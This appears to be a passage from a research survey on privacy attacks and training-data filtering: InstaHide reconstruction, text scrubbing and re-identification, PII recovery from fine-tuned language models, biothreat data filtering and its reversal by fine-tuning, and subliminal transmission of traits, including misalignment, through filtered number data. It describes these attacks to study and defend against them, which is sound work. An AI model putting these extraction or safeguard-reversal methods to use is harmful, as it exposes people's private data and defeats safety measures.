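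| Images | Encodings per image | Largest shift (share of image width) | First attack | First attack, new matching | Second attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 10 | 5% | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 5% | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 25% | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Celebrity faces | 10 | 5% | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Celebrity faces | 50 | 5% | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Celebrity faces | 50 | 25% | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.63 |

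Better matching alone improved every result. The second attack did better still, even with heavy augmentation or only 10 encodings per image. Scores between 0.55 and 0.72 mean the copies are far from perfect, and augmentation made them blurrier, but the recovered pictures Luo and colleagues show still have recognisable shapes and accurate colours.

A data holder could also release only one encoding of each image, so that an attacker cannot match several encodings of the same image. Carlini and colleagues had already recovered private images from single encodings in an easier setting, although Luo and colleagues later considered such recovery impossible. In the easier setting, the attacker knew the full set of public images, and each encoding blended one private image with three public ones. A neural network guessed the missing signs, and the attacker then found the public images that best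 matched the blend and subtracted them. This identified all three public images in 69 of 100 cases, leaving the private image.

That test used only 9,900 public images, all from the same dataset as the private ones. When Huang and colleagues tried a similar attack on blends that contained random crops of ImageNet pictures, it mostly failed. Encoding each private image only once, with a large or secret set of public images, may therefore be much safer. It would probably also make the model less accurate, since InstaHide's accuracy depends partly on re-encoding the images in every training round.

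### Why learning and matching go together

A model can learn from InstaHide's encodings only if something about the private image survives the random blending and sign flips. Whatever survives is present in every encoding of that image, so an attacker can use it to identify which encodings came from the same image. The attacker can then average out the randomness that was supposed to hide the image. Stronger scrambling would make the encodings harder to match, but it would also leave the model less to learn from.

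This reasoning has limits, because learning to recognise cats requires only that their encodings have something in common. Two encodings of the same cat need not be more alike than encodings of different cats. An encoding designed for one task could in principle discard everything except the class, and the least-privilege theorem also allows this exception.

The proofs also make assumptions about what the attacker can access. The first requires a trained model that works on unencoded images. The other two assume the attacker can run the encoder to make new examples. This is reasonable for InstaHide, whose method is public, but a company could keep its encoder secret and require every new input to pass through it.

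### A scheme with a secret encoder

One recent proposal both designs the encoding for one task and keeps the encoder secret. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (Samuelson, 2026) describes a neural network that reduces each record to a short list of numbers, often just two. The network is trained to make the task label easy to predict and to place records with the same label close together. The encoder stays on the data holder's systems, and only the short lists go to the cloud. Samuelson is an executive at Integrated Quantum Technologies, the company behind the method.

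The accuracy results are good. On MNIST, a simple linear classifier was right 98.61% of the time using the two numbers, compared with 92.42% using the raw pixels. But this comparison overstates the benefit, because the encoder is itself a neural network trained to recognise digits and does most of the classification before the linear classifier runs. An ordinary neural network reached 99.5% in the InstaHide experiments.

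Samuelson claims to prove that recovering the original record is "logically impossible". The core of the proof is a standard theorem that any continuous function from a region of many dimensions into fewer dimensions sends some different points to the same place. So if the data fill such a region, not every record can be recovered exactly. The same is true of an encoder that deletes the last of a record's 1,000 numbers and sends the other 999 unchanged, even though it reveals almost everything.

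The paper makes the stronger claim that attackers in the cloud have exactly zero chance of success. It assumes that they don't know how many features the original records had, and argues that their uncertainty is infinite even if larger numbers of features are exponentially less likely. This is a mathematical error, because a record with *d* features of 32 bits each has at most 32*d* bits of uncertainty, and the average of 32*d* is finite when the probabilities fall exponentially. For example, if the probabilities of 1, 2, 3, … features are ½, ¼, ⅛, …, the average number of features is ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + … = 2. A real attacker would also often know what kind of record a company handles.

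The experiments give attackers more information than the theory does. In the reconstruction test, the attacker uses matched pairs of encodings and original records to train a decoder that reconstructs records from their encodings. The decoder was not statistically significantly better than predicting every feature's average or most common value on any of the eight datasets.

These failures are weak evidence of safety. On two datasets the decoder did far worse than the average image, which it could have matched by ignoring the encoding. On MNIST it did about as well as the average image, but it evidently missed information in the encoding, from which the digit can be predicted 98.61% of the time. An attacker could predict the digit and output the average image of that digit, which should be closer to the original than the average over all ten digits.

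In the second test, attribute inference, Samuelson gave the attacker encodings linked to the true value of a yes-or-no attribute. The attack clearly succeeded on two of the eight datasets. It beat the baseline by 35 percentage points at telling whether a digit was odd, and by 40 points at telling whether a picture showed an upper-body garment.

Both attributes follow directly from the task label, so this is fundamental leakage that no useful encoding could avoid. The MNIST result is another sign that the attack was weak. Odd digits made up 50.8% of the data, so the attack was right about 86% of the time, while checking whether the predicted digit was odd would be right at least 98.61% of the time.

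The attack found no significant leak on the other six datasets, including two of loan and credit card customers. The encodings there may contain little beyond the prediction, which would make them fairly safe. But their small size does not guarantee this, because two 32-bit numbers can hold 64 bits, and 15 bits are enough to give each of the 30,000 credit card customers a different code.

Samuelson advises companies to prevent anyone from linking stored encodings to other information about the same people, and to test for leaks of attributes closely related to the task. This advice is sensible, but it means the protection depends on keeping labelled examples away from attackers, and the proof of non-invertibility doesn't ensure that.

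## Does scrubbing names and details from text protect the people in it?

Scrubbing removes sensitive details from text, but software has to find them first. A tagger, usually a neural network trained on labelled sentences, marks the words that give a person's name, an address, a date and so on. The scrubber then replaces each marked word with a blank, a label such as PERSON, or an invented substitute. Using the same substitute for the same person throughout keeps the text easy to follow, but it lets a reader collect everything the text says about that person.

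Taggers miss some sensitive details and flag other text that isn't sensitive. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, ran Microsoft's open-source tool Presidio on medical and legal conversations. It masked every email address but missed 38% of locations. It also masked every sensitive date, but only 13% of the items it labelled as dates were sensitive dates. The rest included ZIP codes and amounts of medication. The reported scores for the two sets of conversations are almost identical, which is odd for such different texts, so the exact figures may be unreliable.

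Scrubbing can work against one kind of attacker and fail against another. If a hospital publishes scrubbed notes, any attacker can read them. If it also trains a model on the original notes, someone who has a scrubbed note can query the model to fill in the blanks. If it trains the model on the scrubbed notes instead, an attacker can query that model.

### Why private information has no fixed form

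According to *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, scrubbing assumes that someone can specify in advance what is private and that software can find it. A phone number written in digits meets both assumptions. But people can spell out a number in words or hint at it, and most private information has no format.

In the paper's main example, Alice tells Bob that she is getting divorced. Deleting her message leaves Bob's reply, which asks about custody of the children, and his later message telling Charlie about the divorce. The reply contains no name or number for a tagger to find. The message to Charlie states the secret, but in a conversation Alice never took part in.

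What counts as private also changes with time and audience. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak of financial and legal documents, for over a year before publishing anything. The subject of their emails was secret only until publication, but the names of their sources had to stay secret afterwards. A scrubber can't determine from the emails alone which details are still secret.

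Part of the 2022 paper's argument is now out of date. According to the paper, the algorithms of the time could not recognise that a question about custody reveals a divorce, but current language models can do this easily. They still can't use context that is missing from the text, and they lack information about what a future reader will already know about Alice.

### Linking a scrubbed record to a person

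Xin and colleagues tested what a reader can learn from scrubbed text. They used patient descriptions from MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, and real ChatGPT conversations from the WildChat collection. They used a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to split each record into single claims, such as a patient's age or a test result.

The attacker knows three randomly chosen claims about a person, worded differently from the record. For each one, a search program finds the most similar claim in the sanitised collection, and the attacker picks the document with the most matches. Llama then rates each claim in the person's original record as stated, partly supported or unsupported by that document, and leakage is the average rating on a scale from 0% to 100%. Three of the researchers also rated 580 claims, and their ratings agreed closely with Llama's.

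The table gives the results in percent. "Linked" is how often the attacker picked the right document. "Exam accuracy" is how often Llama answered the exam question correctly from the sanitised description, which measures how useful the text still was. For differential privacy, a smaller ε means a stronger guarantee.

| Treatment of the text | Linked, MedQA | Leakage, MedQA | Exam accuracy, MedQA | Leakage, WildChat |
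|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 85 | 69 | 85 |
| Microsoft's Azure tool for removing identifiers | 79 | 74 | 67 | 74 |
| Sanitising and paraphrasing by GPT-4o | 70 | 67 | 67 | 62 |
| Detecting and generalising personal disclosures | 55 | 45 | 62 | 71 |
| Repeated guessing and rewriting by GPT-4o | 54 | 47 | 62 | 54 |
| Synthetic text | – | 48 | 61 | 17 |
| Synthetic text with differential privacy, ε = 1024 | – | 10 | 42 | 12 |
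| Synthetic text with differential privacy, ε = 3 | – | 8 | 41 | 12 |
| No patient description at all | – | – | 44 | – |

The commercial tool lowered leakage only from 85% to 74%. It removed explicit identifiers but left the history of the illness, the patient's habits and the test results.

Some of that 74% is not due to the sanitised text, because the attacker's three facts already imply part of the record, as in the imputation problem. Xin and colleagues scored the three facts alone and got 20% for MedQA and 35% for WildChat. The Azure tool's leakage is far above both. But the synthetic WildChat text scored only 17%, less than the three facts alone, so the experiment gives no evidence that the attacker learned anything new from that text.

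Counting shared words would have been a poor test of privacy. The MedQA text scored 0.71 on a standard measure of word overlap before any scrubbing, on a scale where 1 means fully private. The score was high largely because the attacker's facts were reworded, so matching by shared words often led to the wrong record.

To make the synthetic text, the researchers trained GPT-2, a small, old language model, on the real records and had it write new ones. For MedQA, they gave it each exam question with its answer and had it write a matching patient description. Without differential privacy, the attacker could still infer 48% of the original information.

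Adding differential privacy cut this to 10% or less, even at ε = 1024, which is a very weak formal guarantee. But it also made the descriptions useless for the exam. Llama answered 42% of the questions correctly with them and 44% with no description. One generated patient was in good general health with no abnormalities on examination, but a few sentences later had tenderness throughout the back, arms and legs. Xin and colleagues stress that this reflects one method and not a limit on differential privacy itself, and a better language model might well keep the descriptions more useful.

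### How realistic is the attack?

The patients in MedQA are characters in exam questions, which rarely name them, so a tool that removes identifiers has little to remove. Most of the information that "leaks" is clinical detail, which is why hospitals share notes in the first place. If nobody can tell whose notes they are, that detail harms no one. The linking rate is therefore a better measure of the danger than the 74%.

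The attacker in the main test also has unusual knowledge, because the three facts come from the record itself and may include what a doctor heard through a stethoscope. A neighbour or colleague is more likely to know the details that a MedQA description gives first, such as age, sex and main complaint. When Xin and colleagues gave the attacker the first three claims instead of random ones, correct links fell but remained high, going from 79% to 62% for the Azure tool and from 54% to 39% for repeated guessing and rewriting.

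Other features of the test probably make linking easier than it would be in a hospital. The attacker knows that the person is in the collection. Exam writers also give each case details that point to one diagnosis, whereas a hospital sees many patients with similar complaints. But real notes can be longer and say more about a patient's family and work, which could make linking easier.

The WildChat results partly answer the objection, because the conversations are real. The Azure tool's leakage was again 74%, and the attacker found the right conversation 82% of the time. But the attacker again started with three facts from the record, so the result applies to someone who already knows three things the person told the chatbot. These experiments refute the idea that removing identifiers makes text anonymous, but they don't measure what share of a hospital's patients a curious neighbour could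 identify.

### Language models as readers

Language models can infer personal attributes from ordinary writing, even with no prior information about the author. Staab and colleagues described this risk in 2023, and the following year they used the same ability as a defence, listed in the table as repeated guessing and rewriting. A language model guesses the author's age, sex, education, income, occupation, location, birthplace and relationship status from the text, rewrites the text to remove the clues, and then repeats the process.

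In Xin and colleagues' test, three rounds of this with GPT-4o lowered leakage on MedQA to 47%, compared with 67% for a single round of sanitising and paraphrasing. They say much of the remaining leakage comes from facts outside the eight attributes, which the method isn't designed to hide. The divorce example illustrates the same problem with fixed lists.

Language models can also help identify a text's author. Lermen and colleagues reported in 2026 that the models can extract identity clues from large collections of text and use them to unmask people online. Furukawa and Oprea count this result among the emerging privacy risks. Better models also find more in the same scrubbed text. When Xin and colleagues repeated their MedQA test with GPT-4o in place of Llama, measured leakage for the Azure tool rose from 74% to 82%. A hospital can't recall text it has published, so it has to consider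 future readers as well as present ones.

### Filling in the blanks with a model trained on the original text

A language model learning to predict the next word can memorise names and addresses from its training text. Someone who has a scrubbed version of that text can use the model to recover the missing names and addresses. In *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models*, Lukas, Salem and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, which means they trained the existing models further on smaller sets of texts. They used cases from the European Court of Human Rights, emails from the company Enron, and online reviews of healthcare providers.

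Their attacker has a sentence with a masked name and can ask the model how probable any next word is. The attacker first uses a public language model to fill in any other blanks in the sentence. The target model then continues the text up to the masked name 64 times, and a tagger collects the names that it produces. The attacker puts each name into the blank and keeps the one that gives the whole passage the lowest perplexity:

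perplexity = exp(−(1 ÷ *n*) Σ log Pr[*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁])

Here *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the words, or pieces of words, in the passage. Perplexity is low when the model assigns each one a high probability based on those before it. An earlier attack used only the text before the blank, but this score also depends on the text after it.

With the second-largest GPT-2 model, the attack recovered 18% of masked names in the court cases, compared with 6% for the earlier attack. It recovered 13% in the emails and 2% in the reviews. If the attacker also had a list of about 100 names that included the right one, the success rates rose to 70%, 50% and 28%. Random guessing from that list would be right about 1% of the time. Lukas and colleagues left out every case that the model could already solve before fine-tuning, so these successes come from the private text.

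GPT-2 is far behind current models, so the success rates against it are now mainly of historical interest. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *R.R*, attacked four newer models with a simpler way of finding candidates. They asked each model to rewrite the whole masked passage with the blanks filled in, repeated this 40 times for each missing detail, and used a tagger to collect the answers. The model could therefore use the text on both sides of a blank when it generated candidates, as well as when the attacker ranked them.

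To rank the candidates, they compared the fine-tuned model with the public model it was built from:

score = (*L* − (*L*₀ + *b*)) ÷ (*L*₀ + *b*)

*L* is the fine-tuned model's average prediction loss on the text from the blank onward, *L*₀ is the public model's loss on the same text, and *b* is a constant. The answer with the lowest score is chosen. A common answer such as "New York" may have a low loss in both models, while a memorised detail has a much lower loss in the fine-tuned model than in the public one. A larger *b* reduces the public model's effect on the score.

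The table gives the percentage of masked details that each attack recovered with its first choice. The masked details include dates, places and organisations as well as names. The third dataset consists of synthetic texts from a privacy competition.

| Model | Court cases, Lukas et al. | Court cases, R.R. | Enron emails, Lukas et al. | Enron emails, R.R. | Synthetic texts, Lukas et al. | Synthetic texts, R.R. |
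|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 | 25.7 | 19.1 | 33.3 | 11.7 | 28.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.9 | 14.8 | 8.4 | 20.6 | 8.7 | 26.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0 | 16.4 | 13.5 | 25.4 | 10.3 | 26.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.3 | 11.1 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 7.4 | 22.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from the better candidates. Ranking them by *L* alone did almost as well as the full formula, differing by at most 1.1 percentage points in each of the 12 tests.

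The conclusion that scrubbed training data is not safe needs qualifying, because all four models Meng and colleagues tested had trained on the unscrubbed text. Meng and colleagues also don't report how many blanks the public models could have filled without fine-tuning. Some successes may be lucky guesses at common answers. The attack was better at places than at names, and they suggest that big cities are easy to guess.

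### How much the model could already guess

Furukawa and Oprea designed their experiment to distinguish memorization from guessing. They extended real medical and legal questions from Reddit into longer conversations in which invented users asked for help with tasks such as writing to a doctor. Each user had a made-up name, email address, date of birth and city, so no model could have seen these combinations before. On average, a user appeared in two or three conversations. The researchers ran the same attack on Qwen2.5 7B before and after fine-tuning it.

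Here the attacker always knows the person's name and wants the other details. The attack builds each answer piece by piece and keeps unpromising beginnings for longer than usual. A date that starts "12/3" may look less likely than one that starts "12/1", yet "12/31" may turn out to be the most likely date of all. For cities and dates, the attacker then corrects for answers that are common for everyone:

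score = log Pr[answer | prompt about this person] − log Pr[answer | general prompt]

The table shows how often the right answer was among the attacker's top 50 for the medical conversations, in percent, before and after fine-tuning.

| What the attacker has besides the name | City, before | City, after | Email, before | Email, after | Date of birth, before | Date of birth, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
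| The scrubbed record | 8.0 | 22.6 | 9.0 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| A few keywords about the symptoms | 12.2 | 19.8 | 11.3 | 21.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Nothing | 11.1 | 15.7 | 7.9 | 15.9 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

When the attacker had the scrubbed record, fine-tuning raised the attacker's success by 14.6 points for cities and 11.8 points for email addresses. For email addresses, a few keywords were as useful as the whole scrubbed record, so withholding the record would not have prevented this leak.

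In the legal conversations, guessing accounted for much more of the attacker's success. When the attacker had a summary of the dispute, the right city was in the top 50 in 35.9% of cases after fine-tuning, compared with about 31.6% before. Furukawa and Oprea had excluded New York and Los Angeles, which the original model suggested for nearly everyone.

A list of 50 candidates is of limited use to an attacker who can't check them. With the scrubbed medical record, the right city was among the top five candidates in 3.3% of cases, up from 0.9%, and the right email address in 7.4%, up from 0.7%. The researchers made sure the personal details appeared in the chatbot's replies, because this kind of training teaches the model to reproduce the replies, not the user's questions. A model may memorise less when only the user mentions such details.

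Larger models leaked more. When the attacker had a summary of the symptoms, fine-tuning lowered the top-five success rate for email addresses by 0.6 percentage points in a 3-billion-parameter model, but raised it by 4.8 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and 13.8 points in a 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers also found the leak in a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they fine-tuned and attacked through Google's public interface. With only a name, the attacker had the right email address in the top 50 in 13.2% of cases, compared with 5.5% before fine-tuning.

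### Training on the scrubbed text instead

Lukas and colleagues scrubbed the court cases before training, and this worked very well against their own attacks. The table gives the attacks' success in percent, except for the last row, which is an AUROC.

| Attack on the model | Original text | Original text with differential privacy | Scrubbed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering a masked name | 18 | 1 | 0 |
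| Choosing the name from about 100 | 70 | 8 | 1 |
| Telling whether a sentence was in the training text | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 |

Protecting names is one of the clearer successes for removal. Scrubbing protected them better than differential privacy did (with ε = 8), because a model can't memorise names that aren't in its training data.

But the zeros are partly due to how leaks were measured. Lukas and colleagues used the same tagger to scrub the text and to look for leaks, so a name the tagger missed would stay in the training data without counting as a leak. They cite results showing that taggers found 97% of names in clinical notes but only 80% of care unit numbers.

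The AUROC of 0.82 in the last row of the table means that the model has still memorised a good deal of the scrubbed text. If the remaining details point to one person, as they did for many of the MedQA records, the model may reveal that person's story to someone who recognises it. Lukas and colleagues tested only for masked details, so their experiment doesn't measure this risk.

Furukawa and Oprea also trained models on scrubbed conversations, but they report how useful the models were and don't report any attacks on them. Since Presidio caught every email address, a model trained on its output should be no better at guessing the addresses than the original model. The same can't be true of cities if Presidio missed 38% of locations.

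Scrubbing unexpectedly taught these models to write placeholders, such as "PERSON" where a name should be. General measures of quality fell only slightly. But when a task, such as editing an email, required personal details that the user had supplied, the medical model gave an answer free of placeholders only 64.3% of the time, and the legal model 84.8%. Models trained on the original conversations never used placeholders in these tasks.

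### Using an attack to guide the scrubbing

Blanking out every detail removes more than privacy requires, but whether a detail is safe to leave in depends on the rest of the document. *Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (Pilán, Manzanares-Salor and colleagues, 2024) presents INTACT, a method that replaces a detail with a broader description that is still true. INTACT uses attacks that try to infer the original detail to make the description only as broad as privacy requires.

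For each sensitive detail, INTACT has a language model propose five replacements, ordered from specific to general. For "Catholic", the list starts with "Christian" and ends with a phrase about believing in a particular faith. The same model then reads the whole edited document with one replacement in place and tries to guess the original word. The replacement fails if any guess shares a root word with the original or, for a name, a sequence of letters. INTACT uses the most specific replacement that passes. In this example that is "Monotheist", because the model could not guess "Catholic" from it. If all five fail, INTACT uses a general label instead. Code numbers and people's names always get a label, such as PERSON 1.

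Testing against the whole document is an important improvement on ordinary scrubbing, because clues elsewhere in the text can reveal a detail. When INTACT tests one detail, those it has not yet settled still have their most specific replacements. The attacker therefore usually has more clues than the finished document will contain, so the test is somewhat stricter than necessary.

Pilán and colleagues tried the method on 1,268 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, in which law students had marked the personal details by hand. They measured usefulness by weighting each part of a document by how much information it carries:

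utility = Σ (share of the document's information in the original phrase) × (similarity of meaning between that phrase and its replacement)

A document with no edits has a similarity score of 1. To measure privacy, the researchers trained a classifier on public documents about a group of people that included those in the cases, and counted how often it could identify the person in a sanitised case. Compared with deleting the marked details altogether, INTACT kept more of the meaning and raised the risk of identification by less than one percentage point.

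This is a good result for a method that runs on Mistral 7B, a model small enough for a hospital to use on its own computers. But such a small model is far less capable than the ones an attacker can now use, so a replacement that passes its test may not protect against a stronger model. A hospital could run the same procedure with a stronger model and repeat the test on its unpublished documents as models improve.

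The comparison with deletion also leaves out any risk that remains after deletion. INTACT edits only the details that someone has marked as sensitive, which made up about 11% of the phrases in the court cases. An unusual sequence of events in the other 89% would remain, and a reader who knows the story could recognize it.

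## Can leaving a subject out of the training data keep a language model from learning it?

Unlike scrubbing, data filtering removes the whole document, including any clues around the sensitive detail and any useful material. Many developers now filter routinely. For example, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering out sexually explicit material and scrubbing personal details before training, and leaves filters for specific harms to future work.

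### Filtering out biological threats

O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, one on unfiltered text and others on filtered versions of it. They trained each model on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The first 500 billion came from web pages, and the last 50 billion included many more scientific papers and exercises.

The researchers built their keyword list by having another language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on subjects such as dual-use virology. They kept 6,178 terms that were much more common in those papers than in general biology. The stricter filter relied on this list alone. A milder filter also used only the list for the web pages, but in the last phase of training it passed flagged documents to a classifier, which let the harmless ones back in. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used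 for training.

In a labelled test set, the keyword list flagged 98% of the biothreat documents, but 56% of the documents it flagged were about something else.

The researchers measured what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but not itself dangerous. A model can score 46% on the original test by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped every question that three other language models could all answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model rates how probable each answer is without seeing the other options, and the most probable one counts as its choice. The table gives scores in percent.

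| Training data | Biothreat questions, multiple choice | Biothreat questions, answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97 | 36.34 | 44.92 | 56.05 |
| Stricter filter | 35.37 | 24.44 | 43.21 | 55.53 |
| Milder filter | 33.99 | 26.77 | 44.82 | 57.88 |

When the models rated answers separately, filtering reduced their scores to about chance. On multiple choice, it removed only about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Some of the remaining advantage may come from test-taking tricks rather than knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on deliberately false biothreat documents, the models' scores often rose, although false documents should not teach correct facts. Filtering barely changed scores on general tests, except that the model trained with the milder filter scored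 higher on one reading test.

Even the unfiltered model didn't know much. The researchers stopped at a model that could answer half of the original questions, so the experiment doesn't show how well the same filter would work on a much more capable model.

### Getting the knowledge back

Anyone who downloads a model can train it further. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on 24,453 biothreat papers for about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. This was a demanding test because the papers included some of the sources for the WMDP-Bio questions. The filtered models resisted this training much longer than models with safeguards added after training, which usually fail within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that trains a finished model to disrupt its own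 processing of dangerous material.

But 305 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the models' original training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter would cost less than $100 in computing time. The attacker would also need suitable documents, which could cost far more. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

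An attacker can also put the missing information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for non-experts but easy for anyone who had the abstract of the relevant paper. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt, because filtering had removed facts about biological threats but left the models able to use those facts when supplied. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but combining fine-tuning with supplying the abstract defeated every defence the researchers tried. A person with the same search tool could often find the abstract without a model, so this weakness matters most when the model can do something useful with the abstract that the person could not.

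### Filtering words, documents and proteins

A harmless document can contain a dangerous sentence. GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases quoted in the English pages it was trained on. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore tried removing single tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of the rest of biology. A classifier marked each medical token. The training process ignored the model's predictions of those tokens and, in one version, also replaced the tokens with a placeholder.

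They measured the effect as a loss of computing efficiency. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, was no better at predicting medical text than an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation. When they dropped whole documents instead, the factor was only about 30. With either method, the model scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The effect grew with model size, because unfiltered models improved at medicine faster than filtered ones. But even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective.

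The filtered models could still recognise medicine as a subject. A linear classifier using their internal states distinguished medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as one using an unfiltered model's. But the filtered models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering has a smaller advantage over post-training methods than the biothreat study suggests. They compared filtering with RMU, which trains a finished model to scramble its representations of a subject. For the largest models, undoing token removal took 13 times as much fine-tuning data as undoing RMU, but undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much.

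The AI company Anthropic reported a weaker effect from filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on other tests. Guessing would score 25%, so the model kept two thirds of its advantage over guessing. When they added a second check by the classifier that had done best on artificial test documents, the filter did not reduce the model's harmful knowledge at all, perhaps because real web pages differ from the artificial documents. They did not test whether fine-tuning could restore what the filter had removed.

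Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. These models learn to fill in missing parts of a sequence, and can then predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Removing all viral proteins from the training data of the largest, 3-billion-parameter model reduced the average correlation between its predictions and laboratory measurements by 0.124 for viral proteins. It barely affected predictions for other proteins.

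Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored most of what filtering had taken away, for at most about $80 in computing time. Most of these sequences are public, so an attacker would not face the collection costs that might protect a language model. The cost of recovery rose with model size, but Maiwald and colleagues trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so comparisons between sizes are less certain.

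### Inferring a fact that no document states

A filter finds documents that state a fact or discuss it openly. The remaining documents may still imply the fact together, much as weak proxies can jointly reveal a deleted column. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether language models can combine such hints without seeing them side by side.

In one experiment, researchers gave Paris the name "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of its distance and direction from other cities. The statements never included the real name. The researchers did the same for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, with about 5,000 examples for each. The distances contained some random error, and the known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model could not simply pick a near neighbour.

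Many places are as far from Sydney as Paris is, so one distance cannot identify Paris, but several together leave only one candidate. After fine-tuning, the researchers asked the model which city the code stood for, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. It named the right city 56% of the time on average. It could also answer questions about the city's country and typical food, which its training examples did not cover.

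In another task, models had to learn from individual flips how often a coin lands heads. Telling a 70% coin from an 80% one with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. The models rarely stated the exact figure, but the probabilities they gave to the two answers were enough to classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models correctly. Models also learned to write out simple functions, such as *x* + 14, from input-output pairs alone. They did poorly when each example used one of two unnamed functions and they had to identify both.

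GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. Treutlein and colleagues still thought models of the time were unlikely to infer anything dangerous this way, because realistic cases would need much more complex reasoning. Current models are far more capable, so that judgement needs retesting. But nearly every example in the researchers' datasets was a hint, whereas in ordinary training text the hints about a removed fact would be scattered among billions of irrelevant documents.

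*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups the city result with later evidence that language models can describe a behaviour they were trained to show, even though the training examples demonstrate it without describing it.

### Picking up a trait from numbers

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. They may filter that text to keep out the teacher's unwanted traits. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) showed that the student can still learn a trait from the teacher when the text appears unrelated to it.

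Researchers told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of numbers in a strict format, then fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the student, on them. The student's preference for owls rose sharply. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite.

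The same thing happened with computer code and step-by-step solutions to maths problems. A teacher trained to write insecure code had become broadly misaligned, giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Students trained on its maths solutions became misaligned too, although the researchers had kept only solutions that were correct and looked harmless. Students trained on number sequences also became misaligned, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

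A stricter filter of the same kind would probably not have helped. Cloud and colleagues asked language models to find signs of the traits in the data, and read many examples themselves, but neither method worked reliably. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected students based on the same model but not students based on Qwen2.5, which comes from another company. If the numbers had contained a general hidden message about owls, both sets of students should have learned it. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same starting point. The 2026 journal version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, widens the condition slightly, to base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched".

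A theorem in the paper helps to explain why the starting point matters. The idea can be seen in a simple case. Let θ be the parameters that both models start from, and let θ + Δ be the teacher's after it acquires the trait. If Δ is small, the teacher's output for an input *x* differs from the original model's by about *J*Δ, where the matrix *J* describes how each output changes with each parameter. A student that starts at θ and takes one small training step to imitate the teacher changes its parameters by

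*ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ

where *η* is the size of the step. To see whether this moves the student toward the teacher, multiply it by Δ:

Δᵀ(*ηJ*ᵀ*J*Δ) = *η*‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input. Imitating the teacher's numbers can therefore also shift the student's answers about animals, because the numbers and the answers depend on the same parameters. A student that starts from different parameters has a different *J*, so the result could be negative.

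The argument covers only one small training step and does not show that the student will move far enough for the trait to appear. But Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a simple image classifier. The student learned to recognise handwritten digits without training on any pictures of digits or on any of the teacher's outputs for the digit classes.

### How fragile is the effect?

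In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the animal experiments on openly available models. LoRA fine-tunes a model by keeping its original parameters fixed and training a small addition to them. The rank of that addition determines how complex it can be. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned all the parameters. They found the effect in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1.

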